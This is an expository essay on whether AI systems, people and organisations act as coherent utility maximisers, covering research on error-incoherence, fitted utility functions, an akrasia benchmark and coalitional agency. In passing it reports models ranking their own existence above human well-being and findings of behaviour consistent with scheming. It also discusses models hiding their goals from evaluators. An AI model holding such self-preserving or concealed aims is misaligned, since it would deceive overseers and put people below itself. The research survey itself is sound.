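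Sohl-Dickstein found that the more intelligent an entity seemed to one group of raters, the less coherent it tended to seem to a second group. This was true separately for living creatures, machine-learning models and organisations. If the ratings reflect a real pattern, capable companies are less like maximisers than simple ones.

But the survey measured opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein warned that intelligent creatures may seem less coherent because people don't understand what they are doing. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we can explain less of its behaviour. At least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual because organisations contain people. Sohl-Dickstein described the results as suggestive.

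The instructions also combined several ideas. In a later discussion of his theory, one commenter agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. The commenter distinguished relative coherence (how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could) from absolute coherence (how much the agent can coordinate at all). A growing company can lose relative coherence while gaining absolute coherence, which competitors have more reason to fear.

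For a similar reason, *Notes on the Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment* suggests asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. Sohl-Dickstein had similarly allowed that a system still becomes more effective if its raw ability grows faster than its coherence declines.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. With a suitable measure of error,

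error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that is due to variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests a model's code passed in each of 30 runs. This table applies their formula to a single test.

| Runs passed out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
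|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

On a single pass-or-fail test, the share equals the pass rate, so a model that nearly always succeeds counts as very incoherent because its few failures differ from its usual behaviour.

The main models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They answered multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, fixed software bugs and answered questions about AI safety. The longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The table's arithmetic does not explain this, because the models generally made more errors on longer tasks.

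Harder tasks may simply produce more slips, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Runs in which a model reasoned for longer than usual had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. This does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer in runs where it has lost track of the problem.

The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than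 their variance, which suggested that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

These tests did not include GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were available when the paper appeared, or any model released since. Newer systems that can work for much longer might follow the same trends, or their developers might have trained much of the inconsistency out of them.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this does not follow, because under their measure a superhuman system that rarely erred would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that the small imitation models showed bias because they lacked ability,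 so their bias is not evidence about whether a capable system would have the wrong goal.

One commenter defended the paper's relevance, arguing that a system good at planning but with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, so scattered failures are some evidence against that danger. The post's author replied that a system hiding its goal could look inconsistent but friendly while researchers were measuring it.

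A reply from the paper's side accepted some of the criticism and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. This differs from fitting a utility function. A good rock, paper, scissors player varies her moves at random and can still be a perfect maximiser. A model could also give identical answers on every run yet have cyclic preferences.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

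A more direct test is whether a model's choices between outcomes fit one ranking. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They paired the outcomes and asked 23 language models which one in each pair they preferred. They varied the order of each pair and repeated the questions to estimate how often a model would choose one outcome over the other.

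They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. If x's average is one unit higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the formula fits well, the model's choices reflect an underlying ranking.

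Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more definite preferences and that these fitted a utility function better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if the preference between each pair were an independent coin toss. The fitted functions also included some disturbing values, such as ranking a model's own existence above human well-being.

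The methods behind this result and the one about scattered errors treat inconsistency differently, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues average over orderings and repetitions, while Hägele and colleagues measure the variation that such averaging removes. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it chooses each outcome half the time across both orders, so Mazeika and colleagues record it as undecided, not unstable. Some answers on sensitive subjects do vary a great deal. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

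A stable average could still help predict what a model does over thousands of conversations, much as the average of a thousand savers is predictable, but it is a poor guide to any single decision. A model may also fail to act on the preferences it states in its answers, like Ana, who would have told a survey that she preferred the pension.

### Weakness of will in language models

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, tried to measure such gaps directly. The paper's Akrasia Benchmark contains 132 questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" A model first answers a plain version of each question, then a paraphrase, a version that follows an unrelated passage of about 250 tokens, and a version with pressure to answer wrongly. The pressure might be a remark that many people say London, a misleading list of options or a question such as "It's not Paris, is it?" Yang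 counts a slip whenever a model that answered the plain version correctly gets another version wrong.

| Model | Still correct after paraphrase | Still correct after delay | Still correct under temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99–100% | 98–100% | 96–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 99% | 83–88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 94–96% |

The ranges cover four ways of generating answers. All three models were less reliable under temptation than after a paraphrase or a delay. Among Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, larger models resisted the appeal to popular opinion better but did slightly worse on questions phrased as denials. Yang calls the benchmark preliminary and too easy, and these models are older than the current leading ones.

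The benchmark may not measure akrasia. Someone who says "London" under pressure has acted against their judgement only if they still believe the answer is Paris. If the pressure changed their mind, they are more like Ben than Ana. The benchmark cannot distinguish these cases because it records only the answers.

Yang also asked 11 newer models, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, whether the best course of action was scheming, which means pretending to share one's developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. All 11 rejected it, although OpenAI and Apollo Research had found behaviour consistent with scheming in some of them. Yang regards this as weakness of will. But the same evidence would fit a model that had a hidden aim and gave the answer its questioners wanted, much as Ben's conduct fitted both a sensible account and a reversed one.

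Even genuine akrasia might be worth keeping. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes an agent in which one process maintains conclusions and a less well-informed process assesses whether they are justified. The agent sometimes keeps a conclusion that its own assessment rejects. Making it always defer to the assessment would remove the inconsistency but also make it discard good conclusions. One objection is that an agent that ignores its own judgement succeeds only by luck, so we shouldn't trust it. According to the paper, however, the agent isn't merely stubborn, because it gives up most of its bad conclusions and keeps most of its good ones. Huckleberry Finn's failure to act on his judgement was fortunate for a similar reason.

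### Whether groups of models are more consistent

The simplest group of artificial agents is several attempts by one model, combined into one answer. Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on science questions, averaging the probabilities it gave each option over up to 32 attempts. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same.

Suppose a single attempt has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30, so variance makes up 75% of its error. Averaging 30 attempts cuts the variance to 0.01, which is about 9% of the remaining error. The group is more accurate and much more consistent than one attempt, but most of its remaining error is a bias it will repeat every time, like the thousand savers' shared bias towards spending.

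Using different models would help only if they made different mistakes. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that larger models tend to make more of the same errors, even when they come from different companies. Answers are also much easier to average than actions, because a group of agents usually cannot undo its actions and try again.

Groups whose members respond to one another may behave differently. Sohl-Dickstein speculated that the internal rules of organisations might make them more coherent than individual people, and that developers might therefore do better to build structures in which many models work together. Yang suggested that systems of several agents might instead amplify each agent's lapses, but did not test this. Both could be right about different arrangements. One agent's slip has little effect if the agents work separately and a program averages their answers, but if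 each agent builds on the last one's work, a slip can give the next agent a reason to go wrong too, as one firm's mistaken price did when prices were strategic complements.

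## Theories of agents made of other agents

A company contains departments, each department contains employees, and each employee has conflicting desires. Any of these might count as an agent. Some researchers therefore want to replace the single maximiser with a theory they call scale-free, in which the same mathematics describes a craving, a person, a firm and a civilisation.

### What the mathematics has to do

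The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that this mathematics is missing. He compares the situation to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood part of the subject but few people suspected that one theory could cover it all. He makes three demands:

- The whole and its parts must be the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
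- The theory must describe real conflicts between levels. A company may gain power at its employees' expense, hold different beliefs from theirs, or try to make them more loyal.
- The objects must represent beliefs and aims as well as actions.

Kulveit hopes such a theory could even define kindness between a whole and its parts. Some people suppress many of their own desires, which he calls an internal dictatorship, while others look for arrangements that all their desires can accept. An AI trained to be both helpful and harmless may face a similar choice when those aims conflict, and he would like to be able to specify a fair way for its values to develop.

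Commenters on the post doubt that one theory can do all this. One argues that the human mind is a poor example of an agent made of agents, and that viewing it as one is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Another warns that in physics the rules at one scale often don't hold at another. Kulveit has no general account of when a collection of agents forms a larger agent. In practice, he asks whether treating the collection as an agent helps to predict its behaviour, which is close to the test of prediction.

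### Why members lie about their utilities

In 2025, Richard Ngo proposed a theory he calls coalitional agency, which describes an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that compete and cooperate. He rejects Harsanyi's weighted sum of the members' utilities, partly because members can usually learn one another's utilities only by asking.

Suppose Alice and Bob choose a restaurant by reporting how much they value each option, from 0 to 10, and adding the reports. Alice values Thai food at 6 and Italian at 5, while Bob values them at 3 and 7. If both are honest, Italian wins 12 to 9. If Alice instead reports 10 for Thai and 0 for Italian, Thai wins 13 to 7. If Bob then reports 0 for Thai and 10 for Italian, the restaurants tie and the reports no longer show who cares more.

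A procedure is incentive-compatible if each member does best by following it honestly. Ngo's main example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. If Alice is cutting and knows nothing about Bob's tastes, she protects herself by cutting two pieces that she values equally. If she knows that he wants only the icing, she can cut unevenly to her own advantage, so even this procedure isn't always incentive-compatible. Members could also take charge of different types of decision, take turns at random, or vote between two options.

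Ngo thinks members would bargain over the procedure instead of the results, because they cannot foresee every situation. He compares four ways they might combine.

| What the members form | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| A complete plan for every situation | No other plan is better for everyone | Covers only the situations they foresaw |
| An expected-utility maximiser | Satisfies the axioms | Inflexible, and gives them no way to build it |
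| A decision procedure | Flexible, and members can actually set it up | Members may manipulate it, and its behaviour is hard to analyse |
| An incentive-compatible procedure | Flexible, and withstands manipulation | Hard to design and to analyse |

Adding up utilities can be incentive-compatible if members can pay for their influence, though the parts of a mind may have nothing to pay with. Suppose the restaurant figures are in dollars. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from economics picks the option with the highest reported total and charges each person for the loss they impose on the others. Alice's lie gets her a meal worth $1 more to her, but she has to pay the $4 it costs Bob, so she does better to be honest. An outsider must keep the payment, because Bob would exaggerate his loss if he received it.

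### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo also approaches coalitional agency from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and a goal is a prediction so rigid that the brain acts to make it true instead of revising it. For example, someone reaching for a cup first predicts that their hand will be on it. Ngo thinks the theory leaves out conflicts in which one goal develops tactics against another.

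He defines a subagent, or part of a larger agent, as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident ones, which may reward parts that exaggerate their confidence. Ngo suggests three replacements:

- Prediction markets for beliefs. Subagents buy and sell shares in claims about the world, and those that predict badly lose money and influence. The market price serves as the whole agent's belief.
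- Auctions for actions. A complex plan fails unless one subagent controls all its steps, so subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and keep whatever reward it earns. A sensible subagent bids no more than it expects to earn.
- Voting for values. No later observation shows which values were right, so nothing could settle bets about them. Ngo favours the random ballot, which Toby Ord and a co-author had proposed for weighing moral theories. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

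A random ballot encourages subagents to compromise, but it doesn't make them keep to a compromise. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each. Each values its own favourite at 10, its rival's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 8. If both vote for their favourites, each expects 5, but if both vote for the compromise, each gets 8. A subagent that promises to compromise and then votes for its favourite expects 9, provided the other votes for the compromise. Ngo also accepts that bargaining gives subagents a reason to start from extreme positions to win bigger concessions.

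He gives an argument against the weighted sum and draws on existing mathematical work for the markets and auctions, but he describes his preference for auctions as a hunch. His central claim, which he calls the coalitional agency hypothesis, is a conjecture that maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would in many cases arrive at something like his combination of markets, auctions and votes. Market prices would then serve as the whole's beliefs and the results of votes as its goals, so it would meet Kulveit's demand that the whole be an agent too.

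Ngo cites Critch's bargains as support for his proposal, because they shift weight towards whichever party has forecast better, much as a market shifts wealth towards better traders. But the bargains still maximise a weighted sum and involve no auctions or votes, so they support the proposal's market for beliefs more than the rest of it.

### Pooling agents as probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out part of such a theory mathematically. They represent an agent as a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. As in active inference, a high probability means the agent both expects an outcome and favours it. An outcome's utility to the agent is the logarithm of the outcome's probability. Training a language model rewards the same quantity, the logarithm of the probability the model gives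 to the correct text.

If the members' utilities are added up with weights β₁ to βₙ that sum to 1, and the total is turned back into probabilities, the whole agent gives each outcome o the probability

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called logarithmic pooling. It is the same weighted product that Dietrich used to combine beliefs, but here the probabilities also stand for what the members want. An outcome that one member considers almost impossible gets a low probability from the whole, so each member has something like a veto.

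To decide whether member i gains by joining, Lee and colleagues compare its expected utility under the pool with its expected utility under its own probabilities:

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

In an example that follows their construction, two equally weighted parts of a person are planning an evening. Both favour dinner with friends, but otherwise one would work and the other would watch television.

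| | Dinner | Work | Television | Gain to each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part alone | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | |
| Second part alone | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | +0.129 |
| Ordinary average | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | −0.228 |

With natural logarithms, each part has an expected utility of −0.333 alone and −0.204 in the pool. Both gain because the pool multiplies their probabilities for each option and takes the square root. For work and television, this gives √(0.100 × 0.001) = 0.01, so both become unlikely and most of their probability goes to dinner.

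With only two outcomes, the parts cannot differ about their second choices in this way. Suppose the choice is between dinner and work, and the parts give dinner probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The pool gives it 0.786, so the first part gains 0.075 but the second loses 0.250. The pooled probability always lies between those of the parts, so pooling makes the more confident part worse off if they favour the same outcome, and both worse off if they favour different ones.

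Lee and colleagues also prove that an ordinary average can never benefit one member without harming another, however many outcomes there are. Averaging amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide. The random ballot that Ngo favoured does the same, unless the members first agree on a compromise.

These gains are weaker evidence of cooperation than they seem. The first part would gain 0.226, more than the pool gives it, if it went to dinner for certain. The pool benefits the first part by making the whole more decisive, which that part could have done alone. John and David, by contrast, needed each other's consent to get better pizzas.

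The theory also allows a part to gain while the smaller parts inside it all lose. Suppose the first part consists of two equally weighted smaller parts. One gives dinner, work and television probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, and the other gives them 0.9872, 0.0122 and 0.0006, which pool to the first part's probabilities. When the first part joins the second, it gains 0.129, but its two smaller parts lose 0.060 and 0.070 because the chance of television has risen to 1.1%. Lee and colleagues prove the general result that a part's gain need not pass to the parts within it.

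They also prove that any agent of this kind can be divided into any number of different subagents. We therefore can't infer an agent's subagents from its probabilities alone, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that we can't infer a person's wants from his behaviour alone. Someone who claims to have found a mind's subagents needs evidence from inside the mind, or a reason to prefer one division to the others.

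Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to show a good trait seems to make the opposite trait easier to bring out. They show that if a benevolent part gains weight, no other benevolent part loses weight, and the whole's behaviour barely changes, then some opposing part must gain weight too. This follows almost directly from the assumption that behaviour barely changes, since something has to cancel the benevolent part's extra influence. They don't claim to have found such parts in any particular model.

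### Testing whether a group is one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, start from groups that researchers can observe. They treat a group as one agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with a single rational agent still predicts the effects of intervening in the situation. They call the agent trivial if it behaves the same way whatever its circumstances, because a constant utility function would fit any behaviour.

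One of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples is the actor-critic system, a common design for learning machines. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses whichever action the critic rates highest. Neither part aims at the reward, since the critic's goal is accurate predictions and the actor's is high ratings. But they prove that, in a simple version of the system, the pair behaves exactly like one agent maximising the reward. Harsanyi's formula would require that agent's goal to be a weighted sum of the parts' goals, but it isn't, because the parts play different roles.

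They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen benefited from local pollution up to a point but suffered from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a forecast that assumed no change.

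| Voting method | Error, treating countries as agents | Error, assuming no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median of citizens' choices | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen chosen at random | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first two methods made the countries behave much like single agents. When a random citizen decided, the model's predictions were less accurate than assuming no change. This is a problem for Ngo's random ballot, though perhaps not a serious one, because the model made definite predictions about a random choice. A model that predicted probabilities might do better. Bargaining could also make a random ballot more predictable by leading most voters to support the same compromise.

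Jørgensen and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept. The countries' assumed utility functions had the same form as their citizens', and every citizen responded perfectly to the others. The simulation provides no evidence about how well the method would work for a country of weak-willed people.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a stricter standard, drawn from the study of living things. Treating a collection of cells as one agent requires evidence that it maintains the constraints that hold it together, has its own standard for whether it is surviving, and senses and responds to its surroundings in ways that its parts' agency doesn't fully explain. Interaction between the cells isn't enough. The simulated countries pass the predictive test under two voting methods, but nothing in the simulation suggests they would pass this one.

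The difference between these standards may matter more if companies become fully automated. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that AI agents could form such companies, with beliefs and motives distinct from those of any member. Developers might design them, or they might emerge unintentionally from markets in AI services. A regulator could use the predictive test to forecast what such a company will do next, but would have more reason to look for the features that *A Matter of Time* describes when asking whether the company will try to preserve itself.

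### Whether weakness of will is a failure of the whole

Ngo's theory allows members to be incoherent. A person in a firm may have conflicting desires, and each desire may contain further conflicts. He expects this subdivision to end with simple agents with one narrow task, such as picking up a cup. Such an agent might have a utility of 1 if it holds the cup within a second, 0 if it doesn't and −10 if it knocks the cup over, so it could be a maximiser on a very small scale. Incoherence at higher levels would then come from the way coherent parts combine.

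In Lee and colleagues' model, an agent's probabilities describe both what it wants and what it tends to do, so it cannot steadily want one thing and do another. Like revealed preference theory, the model excludes weakness of will by definition. It can, however, represent a change of plan if the weights on an agent's parts change. Suppose one part of Ben gives saving his bonus a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2. With equal weights, he saves with a probability of 0.6. If being near the coat raises the second part's weight to three quarters, the probability falls to 0.38, although neither part's probability has changed.

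Ben's purchase is a failure only if his parts had agreed to save and one of them broke the agreement, so that the whole did not keep its plan. If the parts were just competing for control, the purchase is a normal result of that competition. Pettit similarly distinguishes a crowd from an organised group, which can be weak-willed only because it has a procedure for reaching judgements.

Sebo (2014) makes the comparison within one person in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, arguing that people can rationally do what they think best for "part of me" while acting against what they think best for "me". Ana's purchase is then rational from the standpoint of the part of her that wants the coat, but akratic from her more comprehensive standpoint. The forum post *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* calls an agent coherent, roughly, if it switches to a better strategy for its goals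 when it becomes aware of one. Ana fails this test because she knows of a better strategy for her goals and doesn't switch, but the part of her that wants the coat doesn't fail it, because that part has no better strategy to switch to.

A theory therefore needs to represent the whole agent's judgement separately from its actions. Ngo's proposal can do this because the parts vote on the whole's values and bid in auctions to decide its actions. Ana's parts could vote for the pension while the part that wants the coat won the auction. If the reward for a plan depended on the vote, that part would earn less than it bid and eventually run out of money. Persistent akrasia would then suggest that the auction was badly designed. People can overspend for decades, so either their minds don't work this way or purchases like the coat bring a reward that their considered values don't control.

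An earlier post by Ngo, *Coalitional agency*, considers why the parts of an agent would keep agreements that nobody enforces. An agent that breaks its past self's commitments has less reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Ainslie's account of willpower uses a similar idea. Ngo admits that later selves may be under great pressure to break commitments, especially if the earlier self was badly mistaken, but adds that an agent whose abilities grow can often honour its earlier wishes easily, as an adult can afford what they longed for as a child. This is little help to Ben, because he has to give up the coat when he most wants it.

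*Can I refer to “conflicting motor programs” as “conflicting subagents” instead?* objects that akrasia doesn't require agents inside the mind, only several programs active at once and some process for managing conflicts between them. It also warns that people who believe in subagents may come to see parts of themselves as enemies, or themselves as victims.

The predictive test is one way to tell these views apart. Suppose Maud, who presses the snooze button every morning, moves her alarm clock across the room. If she then gets up, a habit of reaching for the button explains her earlier behaviour well enough. If she instead finds new ways to stay in bed, such as moving the clock back at midnight or deciding that she is ill, treating part of her as an agent that wants to sleep would predict more of what she does.

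### Whether coalitions collapse into dictatorships

A critic of Ngo's theory argues that coalitions are unstable because their members could pick a leader at random and let it decide everything, which would turn the coalition into an ordinary maximiser. He gives the example of the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialised organisms so closely joined that it looks like a single jellyfish. Its parts evolved to serve the colony, and he thinks the parts of any highly optimised agent would also come to serve the whole. He adds that a basic chess program plays well with one fixed goal and no subagents.

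Ngo replies that choosing a leader at random is very wasteful, since each subagent in the random-ballot example expects 5 from a random leader but could have 8 from the compromise. He accepts that one member can take control of a coalition, as a dictator can take control of a country, but says that countries that avoid dictatorship tend to overtake dictatorships. Another commenter doubts that this will last, because democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century and a dictator whose machines did all the work would depend much less on the people.

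Ngo's point about waste depends on what the members want. Alice and Bob, who value cake in proportion to how much they get, would lose nothing by choosing a leader at random instead of sharing the cake. When a random choice would be wasteful, the members could instead appoint a leader that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities rather than its own. A commenter on Ngo's proposal argues that any merger produces a maximiser of this kind, sometimes after a coin toss, if no member could do better without another doing worse. Ngo answers that such a merger works only under idealised bargaining, since it gives members reasons to lie and break the deal.

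Ngo also thinks coalitions benefit from having members who can understand the world in different terms, an advantage these comparisons leave out. One part of a mind may devise an intricate plan that another part cannot follow but expects to fail, because similar plans have failed before. Forcing both parts to use the same concepts could lose that warning. The chess program Stockfish can safely ignore the usual rules of thumb because it calculates so many moves ahead. He expects coalitions and maximisers to behave alike only when agents can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, which is well beyond the level he would call superintelligent.

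The critic later became less confident that the standard theory of beliefs is complete, but he still doubted that coalitional agency should replace it. Ngo agreed that coalitional agency needs much more mathematics, in particular an account of which coalitions subagents would form if they could bargain over the structure. Rule by one member may also be compatible with bargaining among the others. A commenter on *Coalitional agency* mentions the Persian and Roman empires, which were known for respecting the religions and customs of peoples who surrendered to them.
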